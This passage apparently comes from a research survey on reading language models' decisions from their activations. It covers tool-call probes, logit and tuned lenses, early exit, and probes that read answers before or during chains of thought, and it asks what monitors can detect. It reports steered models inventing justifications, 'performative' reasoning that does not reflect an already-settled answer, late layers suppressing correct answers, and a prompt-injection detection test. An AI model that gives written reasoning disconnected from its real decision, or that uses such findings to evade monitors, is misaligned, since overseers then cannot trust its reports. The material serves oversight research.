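The readout depended heavily on the request. When Wu and colleagues scored it against the tool that each request needed, a separate text model that saw only the request did about as well. A test of planning needs this baseline most, because a person could also guess from "Will it rain tomorrow?" that the weather tool comes next. To separate the model's choice from the meaning of the request, the researchers shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In those cases, the last-layer readout for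 Gemma 3 4B matched the model's answer with that order 172 times and its answer with the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B the split was even, at 76 each. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 92 to 80, too small a difference to pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

At the last layer, steering only makes the first token of the target tool's name more likely. It could not switch any of the eight models from "get_weather" to "get_news", because both names start with "get" and the model then completed the name it had been going to write. In the middle layers, the researchers removed the part of the steering direction that favours the target's name, and at least 92% of the switches still occurred in the three models they examined closely. So some of what they changed there was the choice of tool and not just the spelling of its name.

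An overseer would also like to know whether the coming call is a mistake. Requests that fell almost midway between two tool vectors led to wrong calls more often, and this signal detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on BFCL, a standard benchmark for tool calls. But each model made only 10 to 19 errors, mostly on tool lists in which several tools had example requests. Checking whether a list was of this kind, without looking at the model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Among those lists, the signal's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63, not much better than guessing.

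### Deciding on a call before the reasoning starts

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they act, which should give them a chance to decide whether they need a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict the decision from the activation just before the first reasoning token. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. The AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three of them. (Probes can also decode final answers before or during reasoning, which a later section covers.)

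The probes became less accurate shortly after the reasoning began and recovered to almost perfect accuracy by the end. The decision they read before the reasoning matched the one they read afterwards in more than 80% of cases. The reasoning may have changed the decision in some of the other cases, and an operator who blocked calls based on the early reading would block some that the model was never going to make. Some of the early accuracy could also come from the prompt. A few requests may include no tools, and then the prompt alone is enough to predict that the model won't call one.

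To test whether the early signal affects the model's decision, the researchers averaged the activations before tool calls and those before other responses, then steered along the difference between the two averages. They tried this on 100 new examples for each direction. The table shows the share of decisions that changed under the strongest steering.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
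|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the flips were not just the effect of disturbing the model. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model was reasoning, not only at the position where the probe had read the decision. The flips therefore show that the push can influence the decision, but not that the model had decided before it started to reason. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with its reasoning switched on than with it off, which suggests that the reasoning played some part in the outcome.

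Two language models then compared the responses with and without steering, and agreed on how to classify 161 of the flips towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the response justified the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in 48 it mentioned a good reason not to make the call but dismissed it. Models steered away from a call were more likely to hedge or waver than to make something up.

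In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play music, and the probe's estimate of the chance of a tool call, made before the model began to reason, was 0.16. When the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, it reasoned that perhaps the user was asking for the song and this was the function for it, and it set the volume to 100. A probe that read the steered activations would presumably have predicted the call, but it would give much the same reading for a user who had asked for full volume. The researchers know that the vector caused the call because they added it themselves, but that cause appears in neither the probe's output nor the model's written reasoning.

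## Reading the answer at intermediate layers

An overseer can also look for the next token before the model has finished computing it. In a model with 32 layers, the answer may already be recognisable at layer 20. Reading it there requires no labelled examples, because the model's unembedding can turn any activation into scores for words. Researchers have built several lenses on this idea, which differ in how early they show the answer. One widely used lens tends to hide the steps that led to the answer.

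### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, treats an intermediate activation as though it were the final one. It normalises the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the scores (or "logits"), and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

This can work because layers only ever add to the residual stream. In a model with L layers, the final vector is

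h_L = h_ℓ + (everything that layers ℓ+1 to L add),

and the logit lens sets the part in brackets to zero. If the remaining layers make only small adjustments, the lens shows roughly what the model will answer. If they still have a lot of work to do, or if they always add some constant that the unembedding relies on, the lens may show nonsense.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other open models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often just the last token the model had read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured certain words whatever the text was about. Its average probabilities for each word differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160M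 and 12B Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits. The favoured words come from a fault in the lens, so an overseer would be wrong to read them as the model's early guesses.

### The tuned lens and its training target

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts each activation before unembedding it:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The matrix A_ℓ translates from the format that layer ℓ uses into the format that the unembedding expects, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ. To train them, the researchers ran the model on ordinary text and minimised the KL divergence between the final output and the lens's output,

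Σ_v p_final(v) log [p_final(v) / p_lens(v)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows as they move apart. The model itself does not change.

The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens on every model the researchers tried, with much less bias towards particular words. It also seems to rely on much the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the researchers removed directions from the activations one at a time. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

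Belrose and colleagues see an advantage in training the lens on the model's own output instead of an answer key, because training then doesn't reward the lens for computing things that the model has not. But it doesn't reward the lens for showing intermediate steps either. Suppose an activation represents "Mars" and the model is going to answer "red". Training penalises the lens for displaying "Mars" instead of "red".

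*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports this happening on such a prompt. The paper compares the logit lens and the tuned lens with its own Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how much an activation tends to promote them in present or future text (a later section describes it). The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it produced only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

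The researchers call this a tendency to "skip ahead". They suspect that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and from then on shows the most likely token of that kind. "Mars" did appear further down its list at some layers, but an overseer who looked only at the top word would have had no reason to think of a planet. The early "red" also doesn't show that the model had settled on its answer by 38% depth, because "red" would be a good guess even if the activation there made clear only that the question was about a planet's colour.

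On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken intermediate, the tuned lens recovered fewer intermediates than either of the other lenses, and almost none on two of the sets. Yet it predicted the model's next token better than the other two at every depth. In roughly the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its bias term b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so at those layers it had learned which tokens are common but almost nothing about the prompt.

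The tuned lens is therefore better for finding out what the model will write next, while the logit lens, despite its noise, is better for finding out how the model got there. Using the tuned lens to study how the model reached its answer could be worse than having no lens, because a clean column of "red" looks like evidence that the model recalled the answer directly.

### Stopping when the answer looks settled

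Engineers became interested in intermediate answers because using them could save computation. With early exit by layer, a program checks the intermediate prediction as the model runs and skips the remaining layers once confidence in the prediction is high enough. The invented figures below are for a 32-layer model completing "The capital of Australia is", with a check every four layers.

| Layer | Top word | Probability |
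|---|---|---|
| 12 | Sydney | 0.22 |
| 16 | Sydney | 0.41 |
| 20 | Canberra | 0.56 |
| 24 | Canberra | 0.83 |
| 28 | Canberra | 0.94 |
| 32 | Canberra | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program stops at layer 28 and skips 4 of the 32 layers, or 12.5%. At 0.8, it would stop at layer 24, skip 25% of the layers and give the same answer. At 0.4, it would stop at layer 16 and output "Sydney". The program doesn't compute the rows below the one where it stops, so it can't detect that the answer was about to change.

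In this example, the top word stops changing at layer 20. Belrose and colleagues call this layer the prediction depth. Using the tuned lens on Pythia 12B, they found that the model tended to learn questions with a greater prediction depth later in training. The correlation was positive on every task, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. Answers to harder questions seem to settle at later layers, which is a problem for a monitor if the most important cases to catch are hard ones.

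### How early recent models settle

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) asked how many layers a program could skip if it had better information than any real program has. They ran all of each model's layers for every token and converted each layer's activation into scores with the model's own output head, much as the logit lens does. They then compared each layer's scores with the final ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores point in the same direction. The program exited at the first layer whose similarity passed a threshold, wrote that layer's top token and moved on to the next. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

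The experiments used 100 prompts each from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models solve in writing.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full run | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
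| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers. On MMLU, the older model could skip an average of one and a half layers per token, and the newer one could skip a single layer about once every 17 tokens. (Qwen2-7B scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so its zero there is hard to interpret.)

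Wei and colleagues attribute the change to both training and architecture. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers came to resemble the final output less as training went on, so the last layers may have been determining more of the output. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also settled later than the base version. As for architecture, an ordinary Qwen3 model suited early exit better than a mixture-of-experts one, which sends each token through only part of the network. The trend across generations is uneven, though. On their overall suitability score, Qwen3-8B (0.51) nearly matches Llama2-7B (0.52), and GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model released in 2025, scores highest (0.59). Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family, so the largest current models may settle earlier than the 8B ones in the table.

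The results aren't a strict upper limit either. A program with access to the final output might instead stop at the first layer whose top token matches it, which would lose no accuracy and might skip more layers. The researchers also deliberately used the model's own output head, with no trained exits. A version of Llama3-8B that other researchers had trained for early exit scored 0.54, and the ordinary version scored 0.46.

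Because the model's answer settles late, an alarm based on an intermediate layer will tend to be either late or wrong. When Wei and colleagues lowered the threshold for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the program skipped many more layers, but accuracy fell severely. A monitor that relied on those early readings would often report an answer that the model was not going to give.

The loss may not matter much for blocking an action. A single run through the layers takes a fraction of a second, and the operator's software can hold back the token until the run is over, so a warning a few layers sooner gives the operator almost no extra time. Reading at an earlier position in the text helps far more, as the tool-call probes do when they predict a call before the model starts to reason. Those probes can also work at layers where the output head decodes nothing useful, because they are trained to read whatever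 format the information is in.

### Getting more out of the lower layers

In *SimLens*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that a layer can contain an answer that the logit lens misses. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, they found that a linear probe could recover the answer at much earlier layers than the logit lens could. Their method decodes the answer with the model's own upper layers, so it doesn't require training a probe. At a chosen layer, it keeps only the first and last tokens of the prompt, runs them through the remaining layers as usual, and reads the answer from the last token's position.

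Attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones, so the first token cannot contain anything about the question. If the method produces the right answer from layer 18, the last position must have received everything it needed from the question by that layer. A probe's success is weaker evidence, because the probe may find information in a form that the upper layers can't use.

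With LLaMA-7B on ARC, SimLens's accuracy rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model's by layer 18 of 32. The logit lens's accuracy began to rise only at layer 21 and stayed behind until layer 28. Across two older models and three benchmarks, SimLens averaged 68.4% accuracy at its best layers, compared with 25.2% for decoding the same layers directly.

On newer models, SimLens improves on the logit lens mostly by reading the answer at earlier layers. For Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, its best accuracy was within about a point of the logit lens's, but it was well ahead in the middle layers, by 14.8 points at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and 39.6 points at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. At least some of the late settling in Wei and colleagues' results may therefore come from the output format, with the answer present earlier in a form the output head can't decode.

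Ma and colleagues also built an early-exit program on SimLens. It uses a trained version of the lens that needs less compute, and exits when the entropy of the lens's token probabilities, −Σ_v p(v) log p(v), falls below a threshold. Entropy is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. With this program, the two older models answered 1.15 times as fast at the most accurate settings, and 1.40 times as fast if the user accepted a loss of up to one point in accuracy.

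These results apply only to questions with a one-token answer at a known position, such as "B" or "yes". The researchers also fine-tuned every model on such questions beforehand, although SimLens still beat the other lenses at most layers of the two older models without fine-tuning. SimLens is still an outcome-only readout, since it shows when the last position has enough information to answer "B", but not what the model worked out to get there.

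### When the early and final answers differ

An intermediate layer sometimes gives a better answer than the model's final output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced this effect with misleading examples. They gave models a series of texts with systematically swapped labels, followed by a new text to label. For instance, every favourable film review might be labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer, and compared it with the accuracy when the examples were labelled correctly.

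In the early layers, the swapped labels made little difference. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracy curves separated at around layer 13 or 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with swapped ones. With swapped labels, the full model was right 37.4% of the time on average over 14 datasets, but 47.7% when the researchers zeroed out everything after layer 16. With correct labels, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. The benefit was much smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points).

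The researchers traced the damage to attention heads in the later layers, which attend to similar examples in the prompt and copy their labels. Zeroing only the late attention heads in GPT-J recovered almost all of the gain, while zeroing the late MLPs recovered hardly any of it. Removing five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples and had a negligible effect when the examples were correct.

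Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in models where the logit lens did not work. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses this pattern as a defence. On most of the datasets tested, a model that exits early does better than the full model on inputs with harmful context. An operator relying on this defence would want to know when the context is harmful, because the later layers that copy bad labels also use good ones.

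In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report a mismatch that occurs without misleading examples. They asked open models of 2B to 9B parameters to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" in a single run, with no chain of thought. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models did about as well as guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

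Linear probes could read the correct count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words they had not seen in training. This held whether or not the model answered correctly. For prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the model's eventual answer and the correct one. The gap between them widened sharply in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the correct answer and that a few late components then suppress it.

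The probe results don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The researchers trained the probes on correct counts, not on the model's output, so the probes may be detecting how the word is spelled and doing the counting themselves. Testing on new words rules out memorisation but not this possibility. Probe accuracy also dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B has to produce its answer, so some of the information may not reach that point.

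The evidence for suppression also has a problem. In every prompt the model got wrong, its eventual answer must score higher than the correct one at the last layer, so the gap between them would widen even if the correct count had never been ahead and the late layers had only promoted "1". Patching gives more direct support. In the same Qwen model, restoring one final-layer attention head's activation from a run with the right count moved the model away from the correct answer by 10–15% on the researchers' scale. But Datta and colleagues describe patching as less precise than the lens at isolating suppression.

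An overseer who sees one answer at layer 16 and another at the end can't tell from this alone whether the model is hiding a truth it knows or has revised its first answer. Halawi and colleagues began with a milder version of the first explanation, that the model knows the right label but imitates the wrong ones. Their results fit that idea, but they also fit a model that first labels the text in the usual way and then adjusts to the prompt's different use of the labels. If the user had meant to swap the labels, the late answer would be the helpful one. In the invented example, the late layers also changed the answer, from "Sydney" to "Canberra", and the change corrected a mistake.

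A lens can't distinguish these cases by itself, and with the logit lens, what looks like an early answer may not be one. Halawi and colleagues could conclude more because they had matching prompts with correct labels, and because accuracy recovered when they removed the heads they suspected. An overseer with one odd prompt has neither kind of evidence, but could look for it by changing the suspect part of the prompt or disabling the late components that change the answer.

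A mismatch can still be a reason to send a case for review. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text telling the model to ignore its instructions. They recorded how the tuned lens's probabilities for each possible answer changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and trained outlier detectors only on records from normal prompts. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out prompts with an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer. The detectors' AUROC was at least 0.98 on five of nine tasks, but between 0.59 and 0.81 on the other four, where the attack mostly did less damage.

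A simpler detector, which measured how far a single middle-layer activation was from normal, matched or beat the better of the two lens-based detectors on every task but one. An operator could use either kind to identify unusual prompts. Since neither was trained on attacks, someone would still have to read the prompt to find out whether it contained one.

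## Reading the final answer during a chain of thought

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its answer may be settled long before the text reveals it. An overseer who could tell when the answer is settled would get an earlier warning and would know which part of the reasoning came too late to affect it. On some tasks, researchers can read the answer before the model has written any reasoning, while on others they can read it only at the last step.

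### Three ways to find out when an answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They cut off each chain of thought at many points and, at each point, tried to predict the option the model went on to choose.

The first method was a probe trained to predict the model's final choice. A linear version that read one token at a time mostly failed, averaging 31.85% accuracy on R1, compared with 28.24% for a control probe trained on random labels. R1 apparently doesn't represent its answer at every token, so a probe reading a single token, such as a comma in the middle of a discussion of option C, is unlikely to find it.

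An attention probe reads every token so far and learns which ones matter. In its simplest form, it computes

a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j) and z = Σ_i a_i h_i,

where h_i is the activation at token i and q is a learned vector. The weights a_i add up to 1, so z is a weighted average of the activations. The probe then predicts the option from z, as an ordinary probe would from a single activation. If only a few tokens in a thousand carry the answer, q can learn to give them most of the weight. This probe predicted R1's choice with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over positions.

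Boppana and colleagues take the failure of the random-label probe as evidence that the attention probe reads the answer rather than working it out itself. But no probe, however powerful, could predict random labels on new questions, so this control can't rule out that the attention probe works out the answer itself.

Their second method, forced answering, needs no probe. The researchers end the reasoning early, insert the opening of the answer, and read the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D. If the model picks the right letter, its own later layers can get the answer from what it has computed so far. However, the model may choose a different answer after more reasoning.

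For the third method, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the cut and named the option the first model seemed to be heading for. It could also reply that the text didn't show a preference yet. It was told not to answer the question itself.

### Easy questions and hard questions

The two benchmarks were MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering did well from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text monitor needed much more of it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved gradually.

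To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and compared the slopes. Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs from 0.2 to 0.9 while the probe's climbs from 0.8 to 1.0. The slopes are 0.7 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.5. A large gap means that the text is catching up with something the probe could already read. The real gaps were:

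| Model and benchmark | Probe and text monitor | Forced answer and text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, R1's gap almost disappears, while GPT-OSS's falls by about half. The gap compares only how fast the two accuracies rise, so the text can reveal less than the activations even when the gap is near zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering were still somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

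The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU questions, and the probes' accuracy fell to 67.77% for R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond. A weaker probe would make the answers to hard questions look less settled than they are. But forced answering, which involves no training, shows the same contrast between the benchmarks.

The text monitor, Gemini, was also not allowed to answer the question itself, although a capable model can often predict R1's answer to an easy question that way. The gap therefore shows that R1's text had not yet indicated a choice, but an outsider might still have guessed it without R1's activations.

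In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". As soon as the prompt ended, the probe gave R1's eventual choice a probability of more than 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. In another example, about what a line of Python code would print, the probability the probe gave option B rose to 90% as R1 reasoned. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, not Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

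Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind "performative". Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers are based, explains in its summary of the work, *Reasoning Theater*, that the term is not an accusation of deception. Training rewards the model for correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model.

R1 reconsiders more when it is less sure of its answer, which suggests that phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" are not just theatre. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in R1's answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. R1 changed course 0.020 times per reasoning step in these responses, compared with 0.045 in the others. But depending on the model, benchmark and window size, the probe's reading shifted before the model reconsidered, afterwards, or not at all, so an overseer can't treat each "wait" as the moment when the model changed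 its mind.

### Reading and steering a yes-or-no answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to read the answer at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none of them trained as reasoning models. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The probe direction was the average activation before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no" answer.

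| Task | Probe AUROC, lowest to highest across models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Written reasoning also tended to help most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. On anachronisms, it raised the model's accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

The researchers then replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. They also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronisms task, this changed 52–78% of the answers, while the ellipsis changed only 2–14%. The models didn't need the reasoning to reach their answer, but they often changed their answer when the reasoning contradicted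 it.

Steering along the probe direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions of the same length, most clearly in the two largest models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another abstract of the same work, reports flips in over 50% of cases. That figure means little on its own because random steering also tended to level off at around 50%, about what we would expect if the disturbance had reduced the model to guessing.

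Some steered responses contained invented support for the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one response said limes were the cheapest fruit but rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". Cox and colleagues see the second kind as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, in a random sample of 200 steered errors, a judge model classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, so many of the flips may reflect damaged reasoning.

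The steering continued throughout the response, as in Esakkiraja and colleagues' tool-call experiments, so it could have changed the final word without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues accept this and claim only that the direction influences the answer and is available before the reasoning.

### The sentence that settles the answer

On harder problems, the answer may become settled partway through. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which more reasoning makes no difference. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded p_i, the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence i. The boundary is the sentence with the largest jump,

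i* = the value of i that maximises p_i − p_(i−1).

If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.88 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises most. Every chain of thought has a largest jump, so the definition alone doesn't show that anything special happens there. But in GPT-OSS-20B's maths solutions, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest, so the answer usually arrived in a single step.

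Across competition maths, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. In some chains of thought, the model was temporarily confident in other answers before it reached the boundary. Afterwards it often kept hedging and rechecking, although its forced answer hardly changed.

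In a second test, the researchers altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to problems from AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. When they altered half of the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

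Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That seems too strong, since heavy damage to that text still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison was also uneven, because the model could use an intact solution in one condition but had only a damaged one in the other.

### Stopping the reasoning early

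If the model has already settled on its answer, an operator can save money by cutting the reasoning short. Boppana and colleagues report using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire gives the results for a program that stops the reasoning once the probe reaches 95% confidence and uses the probe's prediction as the answer.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
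|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

A probe of this kind has to choose from a fixed list of options. Scalena and colleagues instead trained a probe to detect whether the model's current answer was final, regardless of what the answer was, so it also works on open-ended problems. On a set of maths problems, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. In its worst setting, the probe signalled too early on about a fifth of the responses, and Scalena and colleagues warn that even a low rate of such errors may be unacceptable in medicine or law.

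Other programs use different evidence to decide when to stop the reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses a probe to detect that the final answer has already appeared in the text. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) forces an answer after each sentence and looks for the point where the answer stops changing. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) estimates whether an intermediate answer is correct, not whether the model will keep it.

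A model can settle on a wrong answer early in its reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined image questions that a model had answered wrongly. Before the reasoning began, the correct option was slightly ahead on average. By a quarter of the way through, the wrong option had overtaken it, and it stayed ahead until the end. A program that stopped the model once its answer was stable would have skipped most of the reasoning and still returned the wrong answer.

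A model can skip all its reasoning and lose surprisingly little accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), on 67% of questions, a forecasting model's immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and mostly increased its confidence in the leading answer.

### Answers that appear only at the end

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that they could not read the answer to some problems from a model's activations until its reasoning was nearly over. They trained small adapters, called Tele-Lens, to predict the final answer from one activation at a time. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the study's 12 tasks.

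In the Parity task, the model must say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The adapter scored 0.51 after Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last digit, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.94 after the last digit. In the Cycle task, the model must say whether a path connects two points in a network. The adapter could read the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

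The models probably had no early answer for Tele-Lens to find on Parity and Cycle, since they also scored near chance on these tasks when they had to answer without reasoning. It is less likely that Tele-Lens missed an answer spread over many tokens, though single-token linear probes had also failed on R1.

On MMLU and common-sense questions, the adapters found early signs of the answer. Xu and colleagues call these signs a rough "gist" rather than the product of a plan, because on almost every task the signs predicted the correct answer less well than the model did when it answered directly. This gap could also mean that the adapters missed some of what the model had already worked out. The signs were still accurate enough to be used for deciding when to skip the reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and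 none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy across all tasks barely changed.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate results as well as the answer. They used short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with three worked examples in the prompt. They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value. The table gives the best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before the model began to write its reasoning.

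| What the model needs to do | Example | Accuracy before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a stated number | B, given B = 2 | 100% |
| Do one sum with stated numbers | B, given B = 2 + 3 | 50.5% |
| Do two sums, one after the other | A, given A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 | 17.9% |

The probes recovered both B and A with near-perfect accuracy once the reasoning was under way, usually a few tokens before the model wrote each value. They never reliably recovered a variable that the problem mentioned but did not need, so the model may not have computed it. The other eight models showed a similar pattern on the two-sum problem.

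Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a different problem. Patching the written steps often changed the final answer, especially when the patch covered the most recent equations the answer depended on. Patching the question had little effect. The original text stayed in place during these tests, so the model could still read the numbers it had written. The results are good evidence that the model used those numbers and had no finished answer stored with the question.

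In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a decision that involves no calculation. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak, for instance to correct a mistaken deadline, or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B started to reason, a linear probe on its activations predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the conversation's text scored 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

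Some of that last rise may come from the text, because by the end the model has often explained what it is about to do, and a probe can detect this from the tokens just written. The low early score also depends on the material. On full conversations, rather than the three-line excerpts of the main test, there was a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed.

*Why2Speak* also exposes a weakness of forced answering. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B decided to speak almost every time, including in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short therefore pushed it towards speaking, regardless of what it would otherwise have decided. When Mendi and Bent replaced the removed text with meaningless filler, more decisions changed than when they only cut it. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the original ones, which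 shows that its content mattered, though the effect was modest. Anyone who uses forced answers to work out when a model made a decision needs a similar control, or they may mistake the model's default answer when interrupted for the answer it was leaning towards at that point.

### Why the results differ

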